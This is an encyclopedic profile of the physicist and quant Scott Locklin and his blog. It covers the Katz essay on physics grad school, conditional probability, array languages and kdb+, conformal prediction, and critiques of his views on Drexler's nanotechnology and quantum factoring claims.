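# Scott Locklin: physicist, quantitative trader and author of Locklin on Science

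## Locklin's own account of the move from physics to finance and data work

Scott Locklin is an American physicist by training who moved into quantitative finance and machine-learning consulting. On his blog, Locklin on Science, he attacks technologies he thinks promoters have oversold, including nanotechnology, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. Outsiders know about his career mostly from remarks in his own posts. For example, Locklin (2026) mentions in *Conditional probability* that one of his jobs outside physics involved calculating "probable ad impressions", as part of a complaint about how physicists learn statistics.

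### The blog

Locklin's subjects vary widely. In four weeks from mid-December 2025 he published an essay on graduate school, a list of the books he had read that quarter, a polemic about regulators and the piece on probability. In the polemic, *Optimizing for old battles*, he argues that bureaucracies go on fighting problems they have already solved. For example, he says American regulators keep tightening the limits on car exhaust while doing nothing about the dust from tyres and brakes. The book list includes Plutarch, a history of Venice and Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation*, a study of inventions that failed or did harm.

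Locklin's prose is profane and often abusive, with slurs and jokes about violence. He writes that public-health officials who want to put anything in food or water "should be machine gunned into a ditch". One paragraph earlier, on folic acid in flour, he admits that he has not "fully figured out" the question and would not stake his life on his view. The force of a sentence in the blog is a poor guide to how much he claims to know. His model for the ridicule is the American journalist H. L. Mencken, and he quotes with approval Mencken's line "One horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms".

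Locklin also runs a free edition on the newsletter platform Substack. In September 2025, its home page, Locklin's *Scott’s Substack* (2025), had recent posts on a Cold War bomber, beta decay, the failings of exercise science and quantum computing. The newsletter directory Reletter lists it under another title, *Locklin mostly on science*, as a three-year-old weekly with 280 issues. Three years of weekly issues would come to about 156. Older posts probably account for some of the difference, since Locklin has reposted at least one article there from 2016.

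### Graduate school

Locklin describes his training in a December 2025 post, *Don't go to physics grad school and other cautionary tales*. By his account, he was a physics graduate student in the mid-1990s and did very well in the early years, then ran into funding trouble, which he links to the "peace dividend", the fall in American defence spending after the Cold War. He ran short of money and took time off to do technology consulting to avoid becoming homeless. About halfway through, he recognised that he was falling for the sunk-cost fallacy, carrying on because of what he had already put in, but he decided to finish and "managed to squeak by". He then turned down a chance to stay in the field because the careers of physicists like himself had "basically zero appeal" to him.

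Locklin is the only source for this account, which he wrote some thirty years after the events. In the post, he doesn't name the university or give the year of the degree.

Most of the post is a full reprint of "Don't Become a Scientist!", an essay by Jonathan Katz, a physics professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Katz received his doctorate in 1973 and had tenure by 1976, but he warns students against the same path because, he says, the job market has changed. The essay refers to a May 2001 magazine issue, so this version dates from then or later, and its salary figures are from that period.

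Katz begins by saying that American universities train about twice as many science PhDs as there are jobs for them. The surplus has done little to lower the pay of permanent jobs. Instead, scientists wait longer for one, in temporary research jobs known as postdocs. Katz's generation found permanent jobs about two years after the doctorate, but most scientists now wait five, ten or more years and often move every two years. In his own department's hiring, one candidate for an assistant professorship was 37 and ten years out of graduate school, and did not get the job. The favourite was 35, and the offer was his first permanent job, with a tenure decision six years later, when he would be 41. Katz compares these ages with those of a doctor who enters private practice at 29 or a computer scientist who has a very good job at 27. Postdocs in the physical sciences started at about $35,000 a year,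 and graduate students received less than half of that.

Katz complains less about money than about the lack of freedom. People accept low pay in science, he argues, so that they can work on what interests them, but they don't get to do that either. Postdocs work on somebody else's ideas, and professors write grant proposals for their competitors to judge. Original ideas do badly in these reviews because nobody has yet shown that they work. The longer someone stays in science, the less other employers want them. In his best-known sentence, Katz says he has known more lives ruined by a physics PhD than by drugs. He blames the federal agencies that pay for nearly all graduate education, and he wants them to train fewer people.

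The physicist Steve Hsu called the essay "right on the money" and added in *Don't become a scientist!* that he would ask a son or daughter about to start a scientific career to read it first. Katz saw the hiring he describes firsthand, but three job candidates in one department are too few to generalize from, and he doesn't show where his two-to-one ratio comes from.

Locklin disagrees with the line about drugs. He writes that he has known more people ruined by drugs, mostly because he did not spend his life as a physics professor. Katz describes how scientists suffer in the job market after the degree. Locklin adds that the degree itself is a series of examinations and defences, any of which can end the attempt. He knew people who spent ten years on a physics doctorate and left without one because the research had not worked out or because the committee disliked them. He says most students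 go into debt along the way.

He thinks people put up with it because higher education is "a glorified IQ test" and, now that nearly everyone goes to college, a physics doctorate signals ability about two standard deviations above the average. He offers no data for that figure, and his premise about college attendance is wrong for the United States, where fewer than half of adults hold a bachelor's degree. He does not apply the theory to himself and counts himself among the exceptions whom school enriched.

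A set of killings connected with Brown University and MIT prompted the post. Locklin dismisses the conspiracy theories about them and is "pretty sure" that the killer, a former physics graduate student at Brown, "cracked after his life was ruined by physics grad school". He gives no evidence about the man's motives, and many people leave such programmes embittered but harm nobody, which counts against so simple a cause.

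Locklin also says that Katz's employer seems to have censored the essay, which survives only in archives. Aldrich (2014) recommended the essay in *Why a Ph.D. in Physics is Worse Than Drugs*, and according to a note on that page, the original had moved to another server. Such a move breaks links even when nobody intends to suppress anything. The university could still have removed the essay later, but Locklin offers no evidence that it did.

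### Why trading firms hired physicists

Katz expected the physicists squeezed out of science to become programmers, but many went to Wall Street. A quant, or quantitative analyst, uses mathematics and programming to price, trade or manage financial assets. Physics Today's *A career in quant(um) finance* (2008) half-jokingly offered readers a choice between seeking a faculty post and spending decades on a theory of everything, or becoming quants and using advanced mathematics to move large sums of money. According to Physics World, some quants devise new ways of pricing financial instruments, others look for patterns in data that they can turn into trading signals, and others write the specialised software that carries out a strategy.

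Some of the mathematics of finance was already familiar to physicists. The Black–Scholes equation is the standard starting point for pricing an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. A change of variables turns it into the equation for the flow of heat, so a physicist who has solved that equation can solve Black–Scholes too. Employers also give a broader reason for hiring physicists. Panchev, of the trading firm Susquehanna, told Physics World that the firm looks less for specialist knowledge than for people who can reason from first principles and are comfortable with questions that may have no answer, and "that's why we like to hire PhDs".

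This seems at odds with Katz's warning that years in science make a person less attractive to other employers, since in at least one industry the doctorate was a qualification. Still, physicists were under real pressure to leave the field. In *Physicists in Finance*, Pimbley (1997) addressed physicists who faced "significant difficulty in the job market" and told them that finance had many openings and paid very well. He also warned that success was far from certain, because the goals, working habits and even dress codes were different. Pimbley was writing within a year or two of the funding cuts that Locklin remembers, so there is outside support for Locklin's picture of physics in those years, even where there is none for his own story. Locklin describes a freer choice than Katz does, since he had an offer to stay when he left.

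### What the physics course left out

In the January 2026 post, Locklin, who has a doctorate in physics, rates his physics education as somewhere between above average and excellent. But he says it basically never exposed him to conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is known to have happened. The idea was of "towering importance" once he was working on advertising data. It took him a while to grasp, and he still sometimes struggles with it.

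The definition is short. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Locklin explains it with a pack of cards. A full deck has 52 cards and four aces, so the chance that the first card is an ace is 4/52, about 7.7%. If the first ten cards include no aces, all four are still among the remaining 42, and the chance that the next card is an ace rises to 4/42, about 9.5%. If the first ten include two aces, only two are left, and the chance falls to 2/42, about 4.8%.

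The same number of cards has left the deck in both cases, but the player knows different things about them. If somebody deals the ten cards face down and nobody looks, the chance that the eleventh is an ace is still 4/52, because the cases in which the ten contain many aces and those in which they contain few average out exactly. Advertising data has the same structure. A good estimate of how many impressions (showings of an advertisement to one viewer) a campaign will get has to take account of what the firm already knows, such as the hour or the page, which an overall average ignores.

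To show that the gap was not only his own, Locklin went back to the two textbooks from which he had learned statistical mechanics, the part of physics that derives heat and pressure from the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. The index of Reif's book omits conditional probability. Ma brings the term up to argue that the subject can do without it, and then, Locklin says, reintroduces it piecemeal. Ma even covers the Fokker–Planck equation without using the term, though the equation describes how a conditional probability changes over time, namely the probability of finding a particle in each place given its starting point. This is a good observation, but two textbooks and one student's memory are limited evidence for a claim about physicists in general.

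Locklin also thinks the physicist Wolfgang Pauli took an interest in synchronicity, Carl Jung's idea of meaningful coincidence, because Pauli had never learned how common coincidences are. This is a guess about what Pauli had learned, and Locklin qualifies it with "probably". Locklin points out that in a group of 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday. That result does rest on conditional probability. The second person avoids the first one's birthday with probability 364/365; given that, the third avoids both with probability 363/365. By the 23rd person, the product of these factors is 0.493, which leaves a 50.7% chance of a match.

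In his example of life elsewhere in the universe, Locklin wrongly objects that the Drake equation uses no conditional probability. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying a string of factors, nearly all of which are conditional. One is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and the next is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence appears. Multiplying such fractions in order is the textbook way to combine conditional probabilities. Locklin's more specific complaint, that intelligent species probably die out as other large animals do, is already covered by the factor for how long a civilisation lasts.

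Locklin is more careful about the arrow of time, the puzzle of why heat and decay run only one way when the laws for single particles work equally well in both directions. He sides with a 1965 paper by Watanabe, who traced the puzzle to conditional probabilities that physicists leave out. He admits that he could not do the derivation himself, being "a mere statistical dabbler". He suspects the same of quantum entanglement, following E. T. Jaynes, whom he calls "the patron saint of physicists who make the jump to data science".

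### Forecasting electricity use

Locklin gives more detail about another job, forecasting electricity use from smart meters. He describes it in *Kerf meets the smartgrid*, an article for the blog of Kerf, a programming language with a built-in database. Each meter records the consumption of a single home, factory or car charger, and a city may have millions of meters that report every minute or quarter of an hour. No two buildings use electricity in the same way. He writes that to automate the forecasts properly, a power company would have to pay "people like me to think about it for a few months".

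The article includes a deliberately crude forecast. Locklin took a table of 21.9 million readings, calculated each meter's average power for every hour of the day in every month, and used that average as the forecast, which is the simplest form of conditioning. For the eight meters whose results he prints, the average error ran from 59% to 4,898% of the true reading, even though he tested the averages on the same data he had used to compute them. Readings close to zero inflate percentage errors, so the worst figure is exaggerated. Locklin called the method a failure and moved on to better ones.

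His real solution, he says, was a program he wrote in Lisp and later ported to R, a language for statistics. It used "metric space and information theoretic techniques", so it relied partly on a defined distance between items of data. He gives no error figures, so a reader cannot tell how well it worked. He does describe trouble with storage, because the data did not fit in memory and his database was not designed for time series. In *Timestamps done right*, a 2016 article he later reposted on Substack, Locklin recalls that most of the work in one forecasting tool was handling dates. R had to convert every timestamp from text each time the program requested data, and this alone determined the speed of the whole system. He was promoting Kerf when he wrote both articles, and the comparison favors it. Kerf avoids the conversion by keeping the data and the program in one place. It is an array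 language, like J and q, in which a single instruction acts on a whole list of numbers at once.

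## Array languages and other neglected tools

Locklin recommended array languages before he promoted Kerf. In "Ruins of forgotten empires", a July 2013 essay on the APL family, he complains that programmers no longer learn from the great designers of the past. OSNews (2013) reprinted a passage on why he uses J and Lush, a Lisp dialect for numerical work: "These languages are designed better than modern ones." He admits to some survivor bias, because nobody willingly uses the bad old languages, such as Cobol. But he thinks programmers have stopped recognising good design and go by money or the number of users instead, and he objects that Lady Gaga made more money than Beethoven.

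J is about as old as Python but has a different ancestry. Its designers first showed it publicly in February 1990, a year before Python's first release.

### How an array language works

In most languages, a program that averages a list has to go through the numbers one at a time, or call a function that does. In an array language, the list is the basic unit. As Vanier explains in *Array programming, part 2*, even a single number is an array of "rank zero", and arrays can have any number of dimensions.

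The whole J program for a mean is

+/ % #

In J, the expression +/ % # computes the mean of a list, such as 2 4 9. The slash puts a plus between neighbouring items, so +/ gives 2 + 4 + 9 = 15. The # counts the items, which gives 3, and % means division. When three functions stand in a row, J applies the outer two to the list and uses the middle one to combine their results, so the answer is 15 divided by 3, or 5.

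The same characters also work on a table. If the rows are 2 4 9 and 4 8 1, then +/ adds the rows together, # counts two of them, and the result is the mean of each column, 3 6 5. The programmer doesn't have to write a loop or risk getting an index wrong. An article on J from the programmers' association ACCU argues that moving data element by element, as mainstream languages still do, is a constant source of special cases.

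Array languages are fast for the same reason. An interpreter is a program that reads and runs code, and it takes time to process each instruction. When a Python loop adds a million numbers, the interpreter repeats that processing a million times. J's interpreter processes the instruction once and passes the whole list to a fast compiled routine.

### From APL to q

Kenneth Iverson invented APL at Harvard in 1957 as a mathematical notation, according to Shustek's *The APL Programming Language Source Code* (2012). *Papers from the Lost Culture of Array Languages* (Programming in the Twenty-First Century, 2012) recounts that Iverson's book on it, *A Programming Language*, came out in 1962, before any computer could run the notation. IBM had a working version in 1966. It kept his special symbols, so programmers needed special keyboards or typing elements.

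I. P. Sharp in Toronto, one of the main businesses built on APL, rented out time on its computer. Arthur Whitney, who worked there until about 1980, told Communications of the ACM that customers used it mostly for ordinary business computing such as accounts, and that he had built a two-billion-row database there.

Whitney contributed to both later branches of the family. In the summer of 1989 he visited Iverson, who was planning a new language, and wrote a one-page prototype in C in an afternoon. According to the APL Wiki, Iverson passed it to Roger Hui, who started work on J that August and demonstrated it with Iverson six months later. J uses ordinary keyboard characters instead of APL's symbols. Hui chose the name because it was easy to type.

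The other branch began at Morgan Stanley in the 1980s, where Whitney stripped APL down for speed. The result became A+, which the bank used for its trading applications for two decades, according to Vector's *impending kos*. He then wrote k, and with it the database kdb+, which his company Kx Systems sold to trading firms. The language q is a layer over k that replaces many of the symbols with English words. Hui and Kromberg (2020), in *APL since 1978*, describe J and k as cousins of APL that descend from Sharp's version of it.

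Whitney likes extremely short programs. He told Vector that he had a text editor in four lines of k and only needed to add copy and paste.

### Matching trades to quotes

Trading firms pay for kdb+ because it is good at questions about time. A typical one is what the market price was when a trade took place. Quotes and trades arrive separately and almost never at the same instant. Suppose the quotes for a share were 100.10 at 10:00:01 and 100.20 at 10:00:05, and the firm traded at 10:00:03 and 10:00:07. An ordinary database join looks for equal times and finds no matches at all. An as-of join gives each trade the latest quote at or before it:

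| Trade | Latest quote before it | Price attached |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | 10:00:01 | 100.10 |
| 10:00:07 | 10:00:05 | 100.20 |

The firm can then compare what it paid with what the market was offering. When the firm tests a strategy on old data, the join must not use later quotes. If it matched the first trade to the next quote, 100.20, the strategy would be using a price that nobody knew at the time of the trade.

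q does this with one function, aj. In traditional SQL, the standard database language, it is awkward because tables have no built-in order. For every trade, the programmer has to find the latest quote time at or before the trade, then look up the price for that quote. If the quotes are already in time order, the computer can halve the search range at each step, so it finds the right quote among a million in about 20 comparisons.

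Column storage reduces the amount of data the computer has to read. A table with a billion rows and 20 columns of eight bytes each takes up 160 gigabytes. A conventional database keeps each row together, so a full scan reads all of it even if the query uses only the ticker, time and price. A column store keeps each column together and can read just those three, or 24 gigabytes. However, looking up or changing one complete record takes more work, which is why a bank would not normally store customer accounts this way.

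The way these languages store data also helps. KX explains in its introduction to q that the language replaces each ticker symbol with a number that points into a list of names, so checking a billion rows for Apple's shares means comparing integers instead of letters. Jd, a database written in J, keeps each column in a single file, which Neward says the operating system can map directly to a J array. The program then treats the file as if it were already in memory, and the system fetches the parts it needs. This avoids the kind of conversion step that slowed Locklin's electricity forecasts in R.

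### Why most programmers use something else

Two days after Locklin's essay appeared, Slashdot user theodp (2013) brought it to a much larger audience in *Remember the Computer Science Past Or Be Condemned To Repeat It?* The post quoted the essay's claim that software design has its own Beethovens and Mozarts, and it drew 479 comments.

One reader complained that Locklin had compared a database costing "$100k/CPU" with Hive, a free system that spreads its work over many machines. The reader added that everyone hated Hive and that a dozen free replacements were on their way. The database's high price doesn't make it slower, so Locklin could still be right about the design. But the prediction about free software has held up well. ClickHouse and DuckDB, both free column stores, now offer as-of joins. The cost objection never applied to J, which is free and has its source code under an open licence,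 according to Jsoftware's *The J programming language*.

A large firm can also build its own system, as the trading firm Jane Street did with a column database called Superstore. Avoiding a licence fee does not necessarily save money, however. According to the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads, the first design document led to an eight-figure hardware purchase.

Two other Slashdot readers gave a better explanation of why good languages stay obscure. One argued that a company needs fewer people if their language makes them more productive, so when two teams merge, a hundred C++ programmers outnumber the one person who uses the better language, and management picks C++. This reader put the usual difference in productivity at a factor of two to five. The other said managers ask who will take over the code if the specialists leave, how to interview a replacement, and whether the company can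 afford one. These explanations support Locklin's view that popularity is a poor measure of quality. They also mean that a manager may be sensible to turn down q, even if it is the better language.

Training is part of that cost. In a comment on Hamilton's *The Future of kdb+?*, a reader who likes the product wrote that systems turn out elegant when people follow the right principles and "an awful mess" otherwise. The reader wanted Kx to teach those principles for free.

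Newcomers to J have to learn that % means division and that three functions in a row follow a special rule, neither of which they could guess. The Python version, sum(x)/len(x), is only a few characters longer, and almost any programmer can read it. Array languages compare better on harder problems, where one line can replace a page and the reader can see the whole calculation at once, though such a line takes longer to read than an ordinary one.

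The critic who brought up the price of kdb+ also complained that Locklin had left out Python, which is probably the most damaging omission. By 2013 Python programmers had been using NumPy, a library for whole-array arithmetic, for years. In NumPy, x + 1 adds one to every item in x, and x.mean() gives the average. The blog Analyze the Data not the Drivel quotes NumPy's developers listing "the infamous APL family of languages" among their guides, and calls such borrowings "Iverson ghosts". Pandas, which builds labelled tables on top of NumPy, added its own as-of join in 2016. Locklin's complaint is therefore accurate in a weaker form, since many programmers used the main idea of array languages every day without knowing where it came from.

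### Kerf

Kerf was an attempt to make these ideas easier to use. In *Kerf*, written around the launch, lead developer Kevin Lawler described it as a time-series database built from the start to take in large volumes of data over a network. It supports SQL and JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, so newcomers don't have to start with symbolic notation.

Locklin made the case for Kerf in his 2016 article on timestamps. In Kerf, a programmer can write a date directly and add "1m1d" to advance it by a month and a day. One short line produces ten dates, each a month, a day, an hour, 15 minutes and 17 seconds after the last. The R version has to generate a monthly sequence and then add the rest in seconds. Locklin calls Kerf an APL that is easier to read than a language data scientists commonly use, and he is right in this example.

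His speed test is less convincing. He timed both languages searching a million timestamps for those in week 10 of the year and at second 33 of any minute. Kerf took 314 milliseconds and R took 4.25 seconds, more than 13 times as long. But his R function finds the week by turning every date into text and then back into a number, which is slow, and he says he did not know an elegant way to do it. The two programs also define weeks differently. For 4 April 2012, Kerf prints week 15 while the R function returns week 14, because the R function in effect starts each week on a Thursday, so the timed queries select different rows. This probably makes little difference to the timing, but Locklin had written of the R function that "it does work".

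He credits Lawler with the language: "I am not tooting my own horn here, Kevin did it." Kerf is therefore better evidence of Lawler's skill as a designer than of Locklin's as a programmer. Lawler has since put the source code of the complete first version online. A second version, rewritten in C++ to do many things at once, is incomplete, according to his *kerf-source* page.

### Neglected ideas in machine learning

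A year after the APL essay, Locklin (2014) made a similar complaint about machine learning in *Neglected Machine Learning Ideas*. He says that textbooks all cover the same popular techniques and mostly don't explain when to choose one over another. He lists eight areas that he thinks deserve better books or review articles. Most of them come from the practical problems of working with noisy sequential data.

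One is online learning, in which a program learns from each new item as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete data set. Another is prediction by compression. File compression programs look for patterns that let them predict the next symbol, and those predictions can also serve as forecasts. Locklin says he wrote an R wrapper for a Java library of such methods by Ron Begleiter and colleagues. He also says he has written "very powerful learners" for finding a signal in noise, but gives no details.

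The list also includes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He was right that it mattered, but it was already less neglected than he suggested. The London company DeepMind had used it to play Atari games in 2013, and it already had a standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, which he mentions only to say that it isn't enough for people outside robotics. He also still used Kohonen maps, an older method for grouping similar data, and wanted to see them revived, but they have stayed out of fashion.

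### Conformal prediction

Locklin's most unusual choice was conformal prediction, a way to put error bars on the output of almost any forecasting program. He wrote that he would be surprised if any of his readers had heard of it. He found a website and a book about it but no Wikipedia entry, and attributed most of the work to a small group influenced by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

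The simplest version needs only a list of past errors. Suppose a forecaster has made 19 predictions on data not used to build the model and recorded the size of each error, ignoring its sign. The forecaster then takes the 18th smallest error. If it is 4 units and the next forecast is 50, the interval runs from 46 to 54.

The reason this works is a matter of counting. The next error will be the 20th. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 cases was equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls within the interval if it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the old ones, and the chance of that is at least 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise it. In general, for a coverage rate of 1 − α with n past errors, the forecaster takes the error in position

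k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* says that, in general, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 19 errors, the upper end is 95%, and it approaches 90% as n grows.

The argument doesn't require the model to be good or the errors to follow a bell curve. Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, stress that the guarantee holds for finite samples and needs no assumption about the distribution beyond exchangeability. The method also works for labels. A program that sorts pictures can return every label it can't rule out based on its past mistakes, so a clear picture might get one label and a blurred one might get three.

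A bad model's intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time, but they are too wide to be useful. The rate is also an average over all cases, so the intervals could be right 99% of the time for houses and 60% of the time for factories and still meet the target, if there are enough houses.

Locklin chose well in highlighting conformal prediction, which is now the subject of a Royal Society journal issue. Nguyen, Barber and colleagues introduce the issue in *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*. The group includes two of the method's founders, Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vovk, and researchers from Chicago, Zurich and Britain's defence laboratory. In 2014 Locklin wrote that he was not interested enough to build a conformal predictor himself, but would like to play with one.

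He hoped it would help with online learning, and it partly does, since the forecaster can add each new error to the list as it arrives. But much of his work was on time series, where the order of the data usually matters. Electricity use rises in a heatwave and stays high for days, so 19 errors from mild weeks are a poor guide to the next error, and the basic method no longer guarantees 90% coverage. Statisticians have since developed versions that adjust the intervals as conditions change, though these need other assumptions or offer weaker guarantees, such as the right coverage on average over the long run.

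## Verdicts on nanotechnology and quantum computing, and the replies

Locklin has used his physics training most publicly to criticize molecular nanotechnology and quantum computing. In both cases he mixes three claims that need different evidence: that nobody can build the technology, that it is a long way off, and that its promoters oversell it. Twenty-five years without a working machine is weak evidence that the laws of physics forbid one, and promoters can oversell a machine that somebody eventually builds.

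### Drexler's assemblers

In the mid-1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" for his proposal to build machines he called molecular assemblers. They would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that the reaction happened only there, whereas ordinary chemists mix molecules and let them collide at random. With the right raw materials and instructions, assemblers could build a huge range of objects, including copies of themselves. Drexler explained the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and did the engineering calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). When other researchers began using his word for fine powders and coatings, he renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

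The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he and Drexler argued about how an assembler would handle its materials. Smalley had objected that mechanical fingers would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler's design avoids this objection because it uses no solvent, but nobody had shown that such chemistry would work on a useful scale.

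In "Nano-nonsense: 25 years of charlatanry" (August 2010), Locklin argued that Drexler had speculated too early to help either science or engineering, and that nothing useful had come of his speculation. He allowed that machines with abilities similar to those Drexler described might exist one day, but denied that Drexler had brought them any closer.

The technology blog Next Big Future replied that nobody had funded the research. There is good evidence for this in the United States. The government was spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology in the broad sense, but according to the journal The New Atlantis, none of it had gone to Drexler's kind, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006. If few people have tried to build Drexler's nanotechnology, its absence is weak evidence that it can't be built.

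The reply does not defend Drexler's promises, however. *Engines of Creation* raised the prospect that medicine would overtake ageing within the lifetimes of people who were then young. One reader, who was 27 when the book came out, remarked in 2013 that he was about to turn 54 and was still getting older.

### The argument on LessWrong

That reader was writing on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Some writers on the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had used nanotechnology in their scenarios. In a typical one, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders some by post and uses them to make the first tiny machines. Leplen (2013), in *For FAI*, objected that such stories made the subject look like science fiction, and that an AI could take power by manipulating people instead. Leplen, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science,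 compared molecular nanotechnology to making a Lego model by shaking a box of bricks while blindfolded.

Others answered that an enzyme holds on to the molecule it is working on, so most of the bricks are not loose. Drexler's factory would go further, using stiff parts in a cold vacuum. Another participant pointed out that this makes the chemistry more plausible but the scenarios less frightening, because a machine that needs a near-perfect vacuum can't spread across the world consuming everything.

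A biologist in the thread offered living cells as a guide to what is possible. Cells tolerate constant errors, and perhaps a tenth of large proteins have a wrong component. They also build from a few dozen standard parts instead of placing atoms freely. The counterargument was that birds would have been a poor guide to jet aircraft.

When somebody cited Locklin's post against Drexler, the replies were mostly hostile. One participant linked to a blog that had dismissed it as "Flamebait", and another checked the post and found little sign that Locklin had read *Nanosystems*. A more patient reader noted that Locklin suggested serious errors of physics without making clear what they were, and wanted a critique that included a page, a design on that page and the reason the design would fail.

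Leplen agreed to try, and posted a list of objections on 29 June 2013. In the comments on *How probable is molecular nanotech*, one reader defended *Nanosystems* as a demonstration of what is possible, not a blueprint. The reader conceded that building things molecule by molecule might well use more energy than ordinary manufacturing, so people would probably reserve it for parts such as computers.

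A participant who had tried to make a career in the field between about 1997 and 2003 came closest to giving an expert verdict, saying that "Drexler gets the physics right" but that the engineering effort is harder to judge. The participant also expected an AI to need longer for the job than Yudkowsky thought. Locklin's complaint about the lack of results therefore stood, but he had not refuted the physics.

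### Nanotechnology since then

Sixteen years after Locklin's post, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, though researchers can carry out some of the steps. In 2003 a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. A factory would have to perform such steps billions of times, quickly and almost without mistakes.

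Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the field, describes one route that starts from microscope tips of this kind and another that uses biological materials, such as strands of DNA that fold themselves into a planned shape. The DNA route has produced many more structures, but they are soft and form in solution, unlike the stiff diamond-like parts in *Nanosystems*.

The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, agrees with Drexler that machines can work at the level of single molecules, since cells are full of them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has done experiments on building with single atoms, said in an interview discussed in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that he does not believe the technique can make large objects out of whatever material one likes. But he praised the "careful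 and clever choice" of chemical system in *Nanosystems*.

Progress is slow even for enthusiasts. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) gave himself three months to repeat one experiment and called the deadline "very, very, very, very ambitious". Leplen's worry about credibility has also proved justified. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the state of the research, traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to Yudkowsky and reports that the critic Émile Torres cites it as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether.

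### The case against quantum computing

Locklin made a similar case in *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit* (2019). A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it would solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

Despite the title, Locklin does not claim to have a proof that such a computer is impossible, and he says he has none against Drexler's machines either. He argues that both projects depend on putting matter into arrangements that nobody knows how to make, and he thinks neither has a sensible first step. Meanwhile, theorists can build careers on papers about what the finished machine could do, so the field can grow for decades without producing a useful computer. He concludes that the field as a whole is bogus, even if some of the experiments are good physics.

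The weak point is the premise about the first step, because experimenters can supply that step. Locklin has nevertheless become more dismissive, and in January 2026 called quantum computers "obviously fake" and wrote that entanglement's one application has so far been useful only for "pumping up fraudulent penny stocks".

### Factoring with a dog

Governments worry that quantum computers could be used to break codes. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to recover the primes.

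His method relies on finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can take the powers of 7 and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, so the quantum computer does that step.

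In 2025 Locklin praised *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025), which ridicules the quantum factoring experiments done so far by matching their results with an old home computer, an abacus and a dog. The paper counts only two successes with Shor's method, the factoring of 15 in 2001 and of 21 in 2012. An attempt at 35 failed in 2019. Both successes used a "compiled" circuit, which the experimenters had simplified using the answer. Somebody who knows that 15 is 3 times 5 can choose to start from 4 instead of 7, so that the remainders of its powers on division by 15 are 4, 1, 4, 1, a pattern of length 2. Factoring 15 would otherwise have needed eight qubits and factoring 21 ten, but such simplifications reduced both to two. Three other researchers had already mocked the practice by using two qubits to "factor" a number of 20,000 digits.

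Larger records depend on unusual numbers. In 2024 a group announced that it had factored RSA-sized numbers on a D-Wave machine, but the two primes in each were only 2 or 6 apart. Adding 9 to such a product and taking the square root, rounded down, gives the number midway between the primes. For 187 the sum is 196, which is exactly 14², so the factors are 14 − 3 and 14 + 3, or 11 and 17. For 143 the sum is 152, which is 12² with 8 left over, so the factors are 12 − 1 and 12 + 1, or 11 and 13. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote this method for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten of the group's numbers, at about 16.5 seconds each on the original machine. Real RSA software rejects primes that are so close together.

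The abacus factored 15, 21 and 35 by division. The dog, Scribble, barked three times, a factor of both 15 and 21, and then five times, a factor of 35.

The joke has a practical purpose, since publicity about these records diverts resources from existing security problems, according to ZHAW, Neuhaus's university in Zurich. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a fairer test in which an outsider multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and throws the primes away. The experimenters would then have to factor ten such products without converting them into an easier problem.

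The paper is strong evidence of overselling, although it mostly targets the publicity. The scientists who factored 15, 21 and 35 never claimed to be setting records, as the paper concedes in a footnote. The paper is weak evidence that the hardware has stalled, because a long calculation fails if errors build up faster than the machine can correct them. Engineers could therefore make qubits ten times more reliable and still score zero on the proposed test.

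### Error correction

A simple code for ordinary bits, which stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote, shows why reliability matters. If each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If each copy goes wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, so the extra copies make things worse. Quantum codes also have a threshold above which they make things worse, but it is much lower, at around 1% for the most common design. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so these codes spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly check the relations between neighbours, and those checks can also go wrong.

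In December 2024 Google reported a logical qubit operating below that threshold. Its researchers enlarged the code from a 3-by-3 grid of data qubits to 5 by 5 and then 7 by 7, and each increase roughly halved the error rate. The largest version used 101 physical qubits and failed about once in 700 rounds of checking. Locklin had said that this kind of first step was missing.

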